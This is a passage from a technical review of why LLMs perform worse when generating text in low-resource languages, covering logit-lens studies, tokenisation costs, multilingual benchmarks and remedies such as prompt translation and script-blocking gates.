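The scoring somewhat favours the hypothesis. A word counts as solved if any earlier layer produces it correctly in any of some 35 languages, while the last layer must produce it in the target language. A good Marathi synonym that is missing from Google's list also counts as a translation failure. Still, some of the measured loss is probably real, because it shrank in a larger model. On four language pairs, Llama 3.1 70B solved about as many words in its earlier layers as the 8-billion-parameter version but got more of them right in its final output, so its TLP was lower, though still high.

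The middle layers' performance also depends on the target language. Aya 23 solved 32.9 percentage points more of the same Spanish words when translating into English than into Amharic.

### Does the same thing happen in summaries?

Ryu and colleagues applied the logit lens to a harder task, summarising English articles in 12 languages with non-Latin scripts. They gave each layer a translation score, which is mainly the share of its top-ranked tokens that are in the target language's script. They also gave it a summarisation score, the highest probability the layer assigns to any token in the reference summary, averaged over the generated tokens. They calculated the summarisation score twice, once with an English reference and once with a reference in the target language.

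In Qwen3.5-2B, the translation score starts rising around layer 20 and jumps at layer 23. It jumps at layer 29 in Qwen3.5-9B and at layer 35 in Tiny Aya, a small model from Cohere's Aya family. The summarisation score for the target-language reference jumps at the same layers, while the score for the English reference stays close to zero throughout. Ryu and colleagues conclude that the models translate and summarise together in the later layers, rather than in separate stages.

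This result conflicts less with the translation barrier hypothesis than it seems to. Both studies find that the target language appears only in the late layers. They differ on whether the model has settled on the content before then, which the summarisation score can hardly show. The tokens of a Georgian reference are Georgian, so their probability can't rise until the model starts predicting Georgian. The two scores would therefore jump together even if the model had settled on the content ten layers earlier.

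The English reference is a fairer test, and the flat score against it is evidence against the idea that the model forms a complete English summary and then translates it. However, a reference is only one of many possible summaries, and a middle layer could hold the right idea as a different English word or in Chinese, which Qwen models represent strongly. Bafna and colleagues accepted a correct word in any language and looked only at each layer's top choice, even when its probability was low.

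Bafna and colleagues' own evidence has the opposite weakness, because it comes from one-word translations. Translating a word only requires knowing what it means, whereas summarising an article also requires deciding what matters in it, so their hypothesis has good support for words but remains open for summaries. They acknowledge that a correct intermediate answer would be hard to identify in a summary. They also don't know whether a model would plan the whole text before translating it or work phrase by phrase. If it works phrase by phrase, both studies could be right.

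Ryu and colleagues also traced factual errors. They identified invented items, such as numbers and dates, that appeared in a summary but in neither the article nor the reference. The probability of these items rose at about the same layers as that of the target language. It was high in the Qwen models but mostly stayed below 0.5 in Tiny Aya. Items that a summary wrongly left out had probabilities near zero at every layer.

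One of their examples is a football article mentioning the Scottish Cup semi-finals. The German summary gets this right, but the Hungarian one gives the final instead, and the Turkish one gives a semi-final of the "Champions Cup". All three summaries are in the right language and come from the same English text, so the model had understood the fact at least once. A single example can't rule out chance, but a translation failure would cause this sort of error.

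### Steering with an English summary

If the content is sound in English, pushing the model towards its own English summary while it writes in another language might help. Ryu and colleagues tried this with Qwen3.5-2B using activation steering, which changes a model's internal vectors as it runs and needs no further training.

The model first summarises the article in English, and the researchers record its vectors as they enter layer 23. They estimate the direction in which English vectors differ from those of the target language, remove that component and average what is left into a single vector, A. The model then writes the summary in the target language. At each token, they move its vector h a tenth of the way towards A:

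h′ = h + 0.1 × (A − h)

An LLM judge graded the summaries from 1 to 5. Consistency means agreement with the article.

| Language | Consistency, unsteered | Consistency, steered | Fluency, unsteered | Fluency, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 3.23 | 3.35 | 4.01 | 4.16 |
| Korean | 3.05 | 3.25 | 3.12 | 3.96 |
| Greek | 2.67 | 2.69 | 3.39 | 3.63 |
| Bengali | 2.63 | 2.61 | 1.85 | 2.48 |
| Georgian | 1.34 | 1.19 | 1.26 | 1.16 |

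Steering improved fluency more than consistency in four of the five languages, which is odd for a method meant to supply content. In Georgian it made every grade worse. Ryu and colleagues suggest that English vectors transfer better to high-resource languages because models represent those languages more like English. The unsteered Georgian grades are also barely above the minimum, so this small model can hardly write Georgian, and better content would not give it the missing words. That explanation would fit the translation barrier, but the differences are small and an LLM judge's grades for Georgian deserve little trust.

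### How much text the model has seen

When a model lacks the words for an answer, those words probably appeared too rarely in its training data. Chang and Bafna (2025, *ChiKhaPo*) tested six open models on words from 2,746 languages and compared the scores with the number of Wikipedia pages in each language. The relation is roughly logarithmic, so a few thousand extra pages go with a large gain for a language that has few pages and almost no gain for one that has millions.

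These word scores also correlate with scores for translating whole sentences, at 0.87 into English and 0.77 out of it, across the languages for which both exist.

Chang and Bafna trained decision trees, simple models that predict a score through a series of yes-or-no questions, to see which factors matter most. The most useful factor was whether the task required understanding the language or writing it, with an importance of 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. Whether the developers list the language as supported came next (0.24), followed by the number of Wikipedia pages (0.19). These values vary so much between tasks that the order of the three is uncertain.

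Models were much better at understanding a language than at writing it. On sentences in 211 languages, Aya-101 got 65.6 per cent of the words right when translating into English and 35.9 per cent when translating from English. Llama 3.1 8B got 58.0 and 26.4 per cent. Some of the difference comes from the scoring, which accepted synonyms only in English because it had no synonym lists for the other languages.

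The amount of text a developer uses also differs from the amount on the web. Aya-101, which was trained on 101 languages, understood an average of 23.4 per cent of words in Turkic languages. Falcon 7B understood only 11.7 per cent in Indo-European languages, which include most of the languages with the most text.

In *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) compared the scores of GPT-4o, a closed model, in 14 African languages, relative to English, with the amount of text in each language in FineWeb2. African languages make up less than 0.5 per cent of documents in this large multilingual web collection. Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly, was 0.85 for sorting texts by topic and 0.64 for translation.

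Azime and colleagues warn that 14 languages are too few for firm conclusions. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.64 in a sample that small is compatible with a true value between about 0.2 and 0.9. The correlation is weaker for translation, the task closer to writing a summary, but the two ranges overlap too much to draw a conclusion from the difference.

Amharic and Yoruba don't fit the pattern well. Gemini 2.0 sorted Amharic texts by topic almost as well as English ones, but its translation score in Amharic dropped sharply. Azime and colleagues suspect that its tokeniser handles the Ethiopic script badly. Yoruba scored about as low as Wolof, which has much less text, and they blame this on known faults in the translation test.

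Neither study tested summarisation, where the relation seems much looser. The fine-tuned mT5 scored higher on XL-Sum in Indonesian and Swahili than in English. Fine-tuning may have taught it much of the vocabulary of BBC news, and ROUGE also distorts the scores. So the amount of text predicts fairly well which words a model knows, but it can't predict a ROUGE score.

### Why English text doesn't fill the gap

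A model could in principle make up for scarce Amharic text by using what it learned from English. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, found that small models do surprisingly little of this. They trained models on several versions of English, each encoded with its own set of token numbers. A model that represented the versions as the same language could learn from all of them at once. But with eight versions, a model needed up to five times as much training to predict unseen text as well as one trained on a single version.

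They then trained models of 87 million to 620 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Chinese Wikipedia. One set-up used an ordinary tokeniser, which lets the two languages share tokens, and the other kept their tokens entirely separate. The two set-ups gave similar results, although sharing should have helped a lot if the models had been using one language to learn the other.

In the worst case, a model shares nothing between languages. If a language makes up 0.1 per cent of its training text, the model then needs 1,000 times as much text in total to reach a given level in that language as a model trained only on that language. Large models are unlikely to be that bad. Howe and Wingate make no claim about them, but the 8-billion-parameter models that Bafna and colleagues tested reached the same concept for many different target languages. Sharing was still far from complete in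 models of about 7 billion parameters, according to a 2024 study that Howe and Wingate cite. It found that the number of facts a model knew in at least one language was more than three times the number it knew in the average language.

### Scripts that need more tokens

The tokeniser adds a disadvantage unrelated to how well the model knows the language. In *METAL*, Hada, Gumma and colleagues (2024) counted the tokens in XL-Sum articles with OpenAI's tokeniser, then drew 100 articles per language from that language's most common length range.

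| Language | Tokens per article | Compared with English |
|---|---|---|
| French | 342 | 1.0 |
| English | 358 | 1.0 |
| Swahili | 519 | 1.4 |
| Turkish | 626 | 1.7 |
| Chinese | 666 | 1.9 |
| Russian | 748 | 2.1 |
| Arabic | 877 | 2.4 |
| Hindi | 1,235 | 3.4 |
| Japanese | 1,327 | 3.7 |
| Bengali | 4,162 | 11.6 |

The articles are not translations of one another, so the ratios reflect both longer articles and finer splitting. In Bengali, most of the difference must come from splitting, because Shohan and colleagues' BBC articles have slightly fewer words in Bengali than in English.

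The choice of tokeniser matters a great deal. Multilingual BERT's tokeniser uses only about 1.6 times as many pieces per word in Bengali as in English. Even that difference matters when a model accepts a fixed number of tokens. Hasan and colleagues cut XL-Sum articles at 512 tokens and summaries at 64, because they lacked the computing power for more. At multilingual BERT's rates, these limits allow:

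| Language | Words of the article in 512 tokens | Words of the summary in 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English | 320 | 40 |
| Turkish | 233 | 29 |
| Bengali | 195 | 24 |
| Telugu | 175 | 22 |

The mT5 tokeniser they used will give somewhat different figures. Telugu and Turkish words also carry more meaning than English ones, so the loss of content is smaller than the loss of words. Still, a long two-sentence summary in Telugu might not fit into 64 tokens, while its English equivalent would fit easily.

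*CrossSum* (2021), a project to match XL-Sum articles about the same story in different languages, ran into the same problem. A program for comparing whole articles, also limited to 512 tokens, often rated matching articles as dissimilar, probably because it had cut them off at different points in the story. The project compared the short summaries instead.

It is less clear that cutting articles short leads to worse summaries. In the nearest test, *mLongT5*, Uthus, Ontañón and colleagues (2023) built a relative of mT5 for long inputs. It uses a form of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the others, that needs less compute. They fine-tuned it on XL-Sum with inputs of up to 4,096 tokens and compared it with the XL-Sum team's published mT5 scores. The table gives ROUGE-2 for models of the same size class. Uthus and colleagues identify every language in the table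 except English and Bengali as having long inputs.

| Language | mT5, 512 tokens | mLongT5, 4,096 tokens | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 16.22 | 15.41 | −5% |
| Marathi | 9.54 | 8.62 | −10% |
| Punjabi | 12.21 | 10.43 | −15% |
| Gujarati | 7.74 | 6.08 | −21% |
| English | 15.15 | 11.38 | −25% |
| Serbian (Cyrillic) | 7.98 | 5.86 | −27% |
| Serbian (Latin) | 6.66 | 4.75 | −29% |
| Bengali | 12.11 | 8.22 | −32% |

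Reading eight times as much of the article did not raise the score in any of these languages. Uthus and colleagues attribute the drop to the less compute-intensive attention, which works less well on short texts. If a longer input helped, the drop should be smaller where articles are long. Four of the six long-input versions lose less than English, but both Serbian ones lose more. Truncation therefore probably has little effect on these scores, though the test changes too many things at once to measure it.

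Longer input helped a great deal in their question-answering results, where the articles averaged over 5,000 tokens. Raising the same mT5 model's input limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its F1 from 50.0 to 58.6. An answer can be anywhere in a Wikipedia article, but a news story usually puts the main facts first, so a summariser loses less by missing the end.

Current models accept prompts far longer than a news article, so truncation matters mostly for results from 2021 to 2023. Splitting words into many tokens could still weaken the writing, because the model has to get more tokens right for each word. Azime and colleagues suspect this happens in Amharic. Nobody seems to have tested this on summaries while holding the amount of training text constant. Such a test would be hard with existing models, because the scripts that tokenisers split most finely often belong to languages with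 little text.

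## Does the gap appear in other kinds of generation?

Most of the scores so far are for summaries in the same language as the article. Researchers have also found gaps between languages when models summarise foreign-language documents, translate, answer questions and hold conversations. The size of the gap depends heavily on the model. Small open models lose most of their score in languages such as Georgian or Irish, while OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5.4 played a set of dialogue games as well in Maltese as in English.

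### Summaries in another language

In *An Empirical Study of Many-to-Many Summarization with Large Language Models*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2025) asked 18 LLMs to summarise documents in the same language or another. They used eight datasets of news, encyclopedia articles, dialogues, how-to guides and technical articles in English, Czech, German, French, Chinese and Ukrainian. They first prompted the models with an instruction and three sample summaries, then trained the open models further on 19,530 document-summary pairs. GPT-4o also graded 500 summaries per system from 1 to 5.

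The table shows some of the results. PISCES is a small model (610 million parameters) built for this task, and Vicuna is a Llama model trained further on conversations.

| Model | How used | R-1 | R-L | Conciseness | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | prompted | 26.0 | 16.6 | 3.30 | 4.83 |
| Vicuna 13B (16k) | prompted | 22.9 | 13.9 | 3.10 | 4.52 |
| Llama 2 7B | prompted | 18.2 | 10.8 | 3.28 | 4.39 |
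| PISCES | fine-tuned | 30.8 | 22.8 | 3.95 | 4.15 |
| Vicuna 13B (16k) | fine-tuned | 38.0 | 30.2 | 4.63 | 4.66 |
| Llama 2 7B | fine-tuned | 35.5 | 27.0 | 4.42 | 4.65 |

As on XL-Sum, prompted models write too much, which lowers their scores. These scores pool all six languages, none of which is low-resource, so they can't show a gap between high- and low-resource languages.

Human evaluators also checked 100 summaries from each of five systems for factual errors. The table gives the number of summaries with each kind of error.

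| System | Unsupported events | Wrong details | Contradictions | Wrong people or things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted | 8 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Llama 2 13B, prompted | 17 | 13 | 9 | 12 |
| Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned | 23 | 18 | 7 | 9 |
| Vicuna 13B (16k), prompted | 12 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Vicuna 13B (16k), fine-tuned | 17 | 16 | 10 | 6 |

Fine-tuning raised ROUGE-1 by about 15 points in both open models, but the summaries also contained more unsupported events and wrong details. With 100 summaries per system, a rise from 17 to 23 could be chance, though errors increased in both models. Wang and colleagues suspect that the reference summaries, which often contain background information missing from the document, teach the models to make things up. Aharoni and colleagues found the same problem in the BBC summaries.

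### Why these models rarely used the wrong language

When prompted, 11 of the 15 open models wrote at least 95 per cent of their summaries in the right language, according to a language identifier. The lowest rate was 81.6 per cent, for Llama 2 7B. After fine-tuning, every model reached at least 98.5 per cent. Rates are far lower in the smallest languages. Mixtral, for example, wrote about three-quarters of its Georgian summaries in English.

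Part of the difference comes from the test. About a quarter of the items (3,650 of 14,150) ask for an English summary, so a model that falls back on English gets the language right on those. If Llama 2 7B made all its errors on the other items, it used the wrong language on about 25 per cent of them, compared with 18 per cent overall. The prompt also names the target language several times and includes three sample summaries, presumably in that language.

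The languages probably matter more. Naming the target language almost eliminated Llama 3's errors in French, but not in Lao. An explicit instruction works well when the model can already write the language fluently, as it can in most of these six languages.

The model versions differ too. Wang and colleagues report 96.6 per cent for a model they call Llama 3 8B, but they link to Llama 3.1, which keeps to the right language much more reliably than Llama 3.

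### One English article, 24 output languages

Ryu and colleagues built a benchmark that covers lower-resource languages. They took 200 English news articles with expert-written summaries and translated the summaries into 24 languages with Google Translate. GPT-4o-mini checked the translations and flagged serious errors in at most 5 of the 200 in any language.

Every model reads the same English articles, so a low score in Georgian can't come from misreading Georgian. The table gives an LLM judge's grades for models that wrote directly in the target language. Grades run from 1 to 5 and are averaged over coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The language groups follow Joshi and colleagues' classes. The middle group is Hindi, Greek, Thai, Hungarian, Persian and Bengali, and the low group is Burmese, Khmer and Georgian.

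| Model | English | High | Middle | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 4.52 | 3.84 | 3.13 | 1.24 |
| Tiny Aya (3.35 billion parameters) | 4.56 | 4.37 | 4.21 | 3.24 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.64 | 4.43 | 4.20 | 3.23 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.75 | 4.59 | 4.40 | 4.14 |

All four models do best in English and worst in the low-resource group. Within the Qwen family, the gap falls from 3.3 points in the smaller model to 0.6 in the larger. But gpt-oss-20b, the largest of the four, does no better in the low-resource group than Tiny Aya, so size isn't the only factor.

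The three-language average also hides large differences between languages. Tiny Aya scores 4.45 in Khmer, close to its English score, but only 1.62 in Georgian, while gpt-oss-20b scores lowest in Burmese, at 2.31. A label such as "low-resource" therefore predicts a small model's score poorly, probably because developers choose different languages to support.

ROUGE can't confirm these grades. Tiny Aya's Khmer summaries get high grades but an R-1 of only 7.3. That score may be unreliable because Ryu and colleagues computed it without a dedicated Khmer word segmenter. The judge may also be unreliable in Khmer, as judges often are in low-resource languages.

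### Writing a language and understanding it

Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *INDICGENBENCH*, tested models on 29 languages of India and its neighbours, written in 13 scripts. They classed 9 languages as higher-resource (including Hindi, Tamil and Urdu), 7 as medium and 13 as low (including Bodo and Santali), based on the amount of web text in each. "Higher" is relative, since Hindi had about 160,000 Wikipedia articles at the time and English had more than 6.6 million.

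Professional translators produced the test data from existing English, Bengali and Telugu material, so the same items exist in many languages. Some tasks differ only in the language of the output, which helps separate writing ability from comprehension. Each prompt included one worked example. Singh and colleagues scored summaries and translations with chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters, and scored answers by the words they share with the reference. The table gives averages over the Indic languages for GPT-4 and for PaLM-2-L, Google's largest model in the test.

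| Task | Output in | GPT-4 | PaLM-2-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise an English article | the Indic language | 17.6 | 21.2 |
| Translate from English | the Indic language | 32.1 | 47.5 |
| Translate into English | English | 54.5 | 65.1 |
| Answer an Indic-language question from an English passage | the Indic language | 23.4 | 37.4 |
| Answer the same question from the same passage | English | 46.0 | 55.9 |

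Both models do much better when they only have to understand the Indic language. Some of that advantage comes from the tasks, because an English answer can be copied from the English passage. Scores also can't be compared directly across output languages, for the same reasons that ROUGE scores can't.

The change between groups is better evidence. When PaLM-2-L translated into English, its score fell from 68.2 for the higher group to 62.6 for the low group. These scores are comparable because they are all for English text. When it translated from English, its score fell from 56.9 to 41.9. That drop is nearly three times as large, though the different scripts may explain part of it.

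Summarisation scores were far higher in English, at 30.3 for GPT-4 and 41.1 for PaLM-2-L. But on questions with English answers, GPT-4 scored lower when the questions were in English (37.9) than when they were in Indic languages (46.0). GPT-4 is very unlikely to understand English less well than Indic languages, so something else, such as answer length, must affect this measure.

More recent results exist for the better-resourced Indic languages. In the benchmark by Ryu and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B scored 4.35 in Hindi and 4.37 in Bengali, against 4.75 in English. The gap is small for an open model with 9 billion parameters, but neither language is in the low-resource group of *INDICGENBENCH*.

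### Translation into African languages

Azime and colleagues compiled results for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on seven tasks in English and 14 African languages. The table gives each model's average score in the African languages as a percentage of its English score.

| Task | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise what a user wants | 96 | 94 |
| Sort texts by topic | 95 | 98 |
| Answer questions about a text | 88 | 90 |
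| Answer questions on general knowledge | 84 | 72 |
| Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 76 | 76 |
| Solve maths problems | 73 | 73 |
| Translate from English or French | 65 | 68 |

Translation, the only task that requires writing in an African language at any length, has the largest gap for both models. The gap in maths is nearly as large, so models also struggle to reason about what they read, not just to produce text.

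Azime and colleagues also compare world regions, using older results for Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. African languages had the lowest average translation scores for all three models. The highest African scores were 46.2 in one translation direction and 32.0 in the other, against 66.2 and 56.9 for languages of western, northern and southern Europe. The lower score in each pair is presumably for translation out of English. If so, the best model's African score is 70 per cent of its European score for translation into English and 56 per cent for translation out of English. For South Asian languages the figures are 90 and 69 per cent.

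### Machine translation in 2026

Newer translation results come from WMT, an annual conference that runs competitions between translation systems. Its main translation task in 2026 covered 23 directions, according to *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026).

*North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes Cohere's translation model, which covers 50 languages. On the 2026 test set, an LLM judge gave it 83.6 out of 100, compared with 81.6 for Mistral Large 3 and 68.2 for Google Translate. This comparison favours Cohere's model because Cohere used similar judge scores to select its training data. On an older test set with a different metric, Google Translate scored 80.8 and Cohere's model 80.6.

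The training of Cohere's model shows how a gap between languages can widen without much change in the average. In the fourth of five steps, the team rewarded the model according to an LLM judge's scores. Some scores improved, especially for preserving meaning, but translation into a few low-resource languages got worse. The average over all languages barely moved (from 80.1 to 80.0), so a developer who looked only at that would have missed the problem. Kocmi and colleagues attribute the decline to the judge, which was weak in those languages. They then repaired the damage with a short final step aimed at the problem languages and skills.

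### Open-ended answers

WMT also runs a multilingual instruction-following competition for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. *Task-Preserving Multilingual Instruction Tuning for Open-Ended QA in WMT 2026 MIST* (Sant, Luque and Escolano, 2026) describes an entry based on Qwen3-8B. The 2026 test had 12,775 prompts in 24 languages. Models had to answer questions about a passage, respond to open-ended requests and summarise English documents in other languages.

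The team trained the model further on instructions in 11 languages, ten of which are in the test. Gemma 4, a Google model, then graded its answers from 1 to 5, before and after this training:

| Task | Ten trained languages, before | Ten trained languages, after | Other 14 languages, before | Other 14 languages, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from a passage | 4.18 | 3.35 | 3.64 | 3.04 |
| Open-ended request | 3.60 | 3.88 | 2.93 | 2.83 |
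| Summarise an English document | 3.32 | 3.51 | 2.66 | 2.23 |

Before the training, the gap between the two groups of languages was 0.54 points for answering questions about a passage and about 0.66 for the other two tasks, which require more writing. This difference between tasks fits the pattern in translation, but it is small. The training nearly doubled the gap in summarisation, to 1.28 points, by improving results in the ten languages and worsening them in the rest.

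In the official results for open-ended requests, the score is the percentage of requirements that an answer meets, decided by a majority vote of three LLM judges. The trained model scored 91.4 in English, 86.0 in Spanish, 65.9 in Turkish, 55.1 in Slovak and 47.8 in Finnish. It averaged 73.6 across the ten trained languages and 62.4 across all 24, which implies about 54 in the other 14. None of the ten is as short of text as Khmer or Yoruba, so a small model can do far worse than in English even in a fairly well-resourced language. Some of the Finnish gap is specific to this system, because five of the seven teams did better in Finnish.

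### Conversation in European languages

Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026) tested much stronger models in *Language Equality has a Price*. They covered nine models and 30 languages, including all 24 official languages of the European Union. The models played 14 dialogue games with copies of themselves. In one, a player describes a word without using certain related words and the other guesses it. In others, the players negotiate or navigate a map described in text.

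A program checks whether the players follow the rules and reach the goal, so the test needs no reference answers. The score is the percentage of games completed multiplied by the average quality of play in those games. A model that completes 80 per cent of its games with an average quality of 75 scores 60.

| Language | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gemma 4 26B | Mistral Large 3 |
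|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.8 | 84.4 | 65.6 | 64.8 | 50.6 | 54.6 |
| German | 90.7 | 85.5 | 67.3 | 70.1 | 57.9 | 49.4 |
| Romanian | 74.1 | 73.0 | 61.9 | 50.3 | 43.0 | 36.0 |
| Estonian | 92.3 | 81.8 | 65.5 | 58.1 | 41.4 | 31.5 |
| Irish | 84.9 | 76.3 | 40.5 | 37.8 | 16.9 | 19.3 |
| Maltese | 92.0 | 75.6 | 45.4 | 64.3 | 34.2 | 12.3 |
| Average of 30 languages | 88.8 | 78.9 | 62.6 | 58.5 | 50.3 | 40.5 |

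The two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, beat every open-weight model in every official EU language. The open models' scores drop sharply in Irish and Maltese, where even Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, scores less than a quarter of its English result.

Across the 30 languages, the open models' scores rise with the amount of crawled web text in a language (Spearman correlation 0.72), but the commercial models' scores are almost uncorrelated with it (0.03 and 0.06). Hakimov and colleagues conclude that Irish and Maltese are badly served rather than harder for models, and that developers need sources beyond the public web to serve them well.

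GPT-5.4 scores lowest in Romanian, which has far more text than Maltese. That probably reflects a fault in the test, such as a badly translated game, more than a weakness in the model's Romanian. Hakimov and colleagues ran each language only once and had native speakers check the materials in six languages, not including Romanian. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to translate the games and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to correct them. The commercial models may have had an advantage because closely related models had written the prompts.

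Languages with equal scores can also differ in cost, because providers charge by the token and most of the tokenisers use about three tokens per Maltese word and about 1.4 per English word. Across all nine models, the median non-English language cost 31 per cent more to run than English and scored 10 per cent lower.

### Stories in Urdu

A model can win a guessing game with clumsy grammar, so the games don't measure how well it writes. Adeeba, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual in Name Only?*, examined the errors in Urdu stories set in Pakistan. GPT-5.1, Qwen-3-Max and DeepSeek-3.1 wrote the stories, with 31 titles per model. A native speaker marked the errors in all 93 stories, and four others independently marked 60 of them, with good agreement (a kappa of 0.81). The team calls Urdu low-resource, although *INDICGENBENCH* puts it in its higher-resource group.

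All three models made basic grammatical mistakes, and Qwen made the most. In a sentence meaning "Zarin quietly put the gun down", for example, Qwen left out "ne", a word with no English equivalent that Urdu requires after the subject of many past-tense verbs. The models also confused terms for relatives that English doesn't distinguish, such as "dadi" (father's mother) and "nani" (mother's mother). One GPT story has a rickshaw driver mention a "gas station", where Pakistanis say "petrol pump".

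Wrong-language output appeared here too, in a milder form. DeepSeek's characters sometimes switched to Punjabi, and all three models put foreign letters into Urdu text, most often Latin ones. DeepSeek did this most and also used Chinese and Cyrillic script. These stray words would barely lower a correct-language rate, but a reader would notice them at once.

Some weaknesses come from models' unfamiliarity with a language's literature as well as its grammar. Ismat Chughtai's "The Quilt" is a famous Urdu story about hidden desire. Given the title, Qwen wrote about an actual quilt and repeated the word 35 times. As a control, Adeeba and colleagues had the models write stories in both English and Urdu from seven titles of classic English fiction. The models repeated the title 3.5 to 5.8 times as often in Urdu.

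The control doesn't compare grammatical errors, so the study can't measure the gap in correctness between Urdu and English. It does show that strong commercial models of late 2025 still made mistakes in Urdu that a native speaker would not. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 are newer, but nobody seems to have checked their writing in a low-resource language in a similar way. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released even newer models.

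When Adeeba and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to proofread 15 of the stories, its corrections matched about 90 per cent of the grammar, agreement, spelling and spacing errors that people had marked. It missed the errors that can be recognised only from the whole story or with knowledge of Pakistan, such as a heroine whose verbs gradually become masculine, or a Muslim character whose family cremates him.

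## What narrows the gap?

Some remedies raise a model's score by getting it to write in the target language more often, which increases the correct-language rate p. Others improve the writing itself, which increases the conditional score T.

The same remedy can therefore help much more in one language than in another. If Mixtral always wrote in the target language, its ROUGE-L could more than double in Georgian but would barely change in Macedonian, where any large gain has to come from better writing.

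### Translating parts of the prompt

Naming the output language in the prompt is easy and prevents most wrong-language output in languages the model writes fluently. Users can also translate part of the prompt into English, because most models work best in English.

In *Beyond English*, Mondshine and colleagues tested this on XL-Sum with GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Mixtral, using 250 articles in each of ten languages. They divided the prompt into the instruction, the article, any worked examples and the output, and put each part in either English or the article's language, which gives 8 settings without examples and 16 with them. The instruction always named the output language and asked for at most two sentences. They translated English outputs back into the article's language with Google Translate before scoring them.

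GPT-3.5's best setting beat a prompt wholly in the article's language by between 8 per cent (Portuguese) and 58 per cent (Uzbek). It beat a prompt wholly in English by up to 28 per cent (Nepali), but only matched it in Portuguese, Persian and Turkish. These gains are probably too high. Both comparison prompts are among the 24 settings, so the best setting cannot score lower than either, and with 250 articles part of its lead is luck. The scores used to calculate the gains also conflict with the paper's detailed results. The summary table gives GPT-3.5's best Spanish score as 28.28, but nearly all its Spanish scores in the detailed results are between 17 and 19.

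The language of the instruction mattered most for GPT-3.5. English instructions went with higher scores in Azerbaijani, Nepali, Persian and Uzbek, which the study classes as low-resource by their share of GPT-3's training data. The correlations were between 0.30 and 0.42 in these languages, but below 0.1 in French, Spanish and Portuguese. In *BUFFET*, English instructions made ChatGPT write its summaries in English, but the prompt did not name an output language.

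Translating the articles into English made almost no difference to GPT-3.5's scores. Either the model could already read them well enough, or the translation lost as much as the model gained from reading English.

For Gemini, by contrast, the language of the instruction had no effect on scores in Uzbek or Nepali, but asking for an English summary and translating it back helped in both. Mondshine and colleagues found no pattern for summarisation that held across models, so users would have to test the settings on each one. Having a separate program translate an English summary back avoids both problems, since the model no longer has to write in the target language, but the quality of the final summary then depends on the translator.

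In the detailed results, Gemini scored exactly 0.0 in some Nepali, Persian and Uzbek settings, and GPT-3.5 scored 0.0 in one Persian setting where Gemini scored 16.31 and Mixtral 16.00. The paper doesn't explain these zeros. Its error analysis covers refusals, answers in the wrong language and superfluous words, such as "Resumo" (summary) at the start of a Portuguese summary.

Wrong-language output is an unlikely cause. GPT-3.5 and Gemini used the requested language in 96 per cent of their summaries, compared with 78 per cent for Mixtral, although these figures include requests for English. Even 250 summaries in the wrong language would probably share a few numbers with the references. A failed run recorded as zero is more likely.

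### Blocking tokens from the wrong script

LLMs can produce words in the wrong language even when the prompt names the right one. When this happened with Qwen3-8B, a token in the right language was nearly always among its top three candidates. Zhang and colleagues use this in their Language Confusion Gate, a small neural network that runs alongside the LLM and blocks unsuitable tokens before one is chosen.

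The gate sorts the vocabulary into four groups: Chinese and Japanese characters, Latin letters, symbols, and all other scripts. At each step it uses the LLM's final internal state to predict which groups the next token may come from. For example, a model writing Thai might be choosing between a Chinese token with a probability of 50 per cent and two Thai tokens with 40 and 10 per cent. If the gate rules out Chinese, the program drops that token and rescales the Thai tokens to 80 and 20 per cent.

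Zhang and colleagues trained the gate by running the LLM, which they left unchanged, on about 78,000 texts in more than 200 languages. They corrected the token scores for vector length, which favours Chinese and Latin-script tokens in some models, then taught the gate to permit every group with a token among the highest-scoring candidates.

The table gives the percentage of translations into Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai that contained characters from the wrong script. None of the reference translations for these sentences contain Latin letters.

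| Model | Chinese or Japanese, no gate | Chinese or Japanese, with gate | Latin, no gate | Latin, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.5 | 0.1 | 12.1 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.0 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.0 | 0.4 | 8.4 | 2.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Translation quality, measured in BLEU, stayed the same or rose slightly. Simpler methods helped Qwen3-8B much less. Explaining the problem in the prompt and always choosing the most likely token each lowered its rate of Chinese or Japanese characters only from 4.5 to 4.2 per cent. Training Qwen3-8B to prefer answers in a single language lowered its accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test by four points.

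The gate's main drawback is that it also blocks some foreign words that belong in the text. It blocked 13.3 per cent of the English words that annotators had judged appropriate in Qwen3-8B's translations. On sentences whose reference translations contain Latin letters, the share of Qwen3-8B's translations with Latin letters fell from 46 to 26 per cent, compared with 38 per cent in the references. News summaries often contain company names and abbreviations in Latin letters, so the gate could lower their quality a little.

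The gate also can't distinguish languages that share a script, so it won't block an English word in a Spanish or Igbo summary. It doesn't block scripts in the "other" group either, such as Cyrillic in a Korean answer.

The gate is also unlikely to help a model that writes whole summaries in English. The gate learns from the model's own candidates, which would then be mostly English, and it always allows the script of the preceding word. Zhang and colleagues tested it on translation, knowledge questions and programming, but not on summarisation.

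### Adding a language vector

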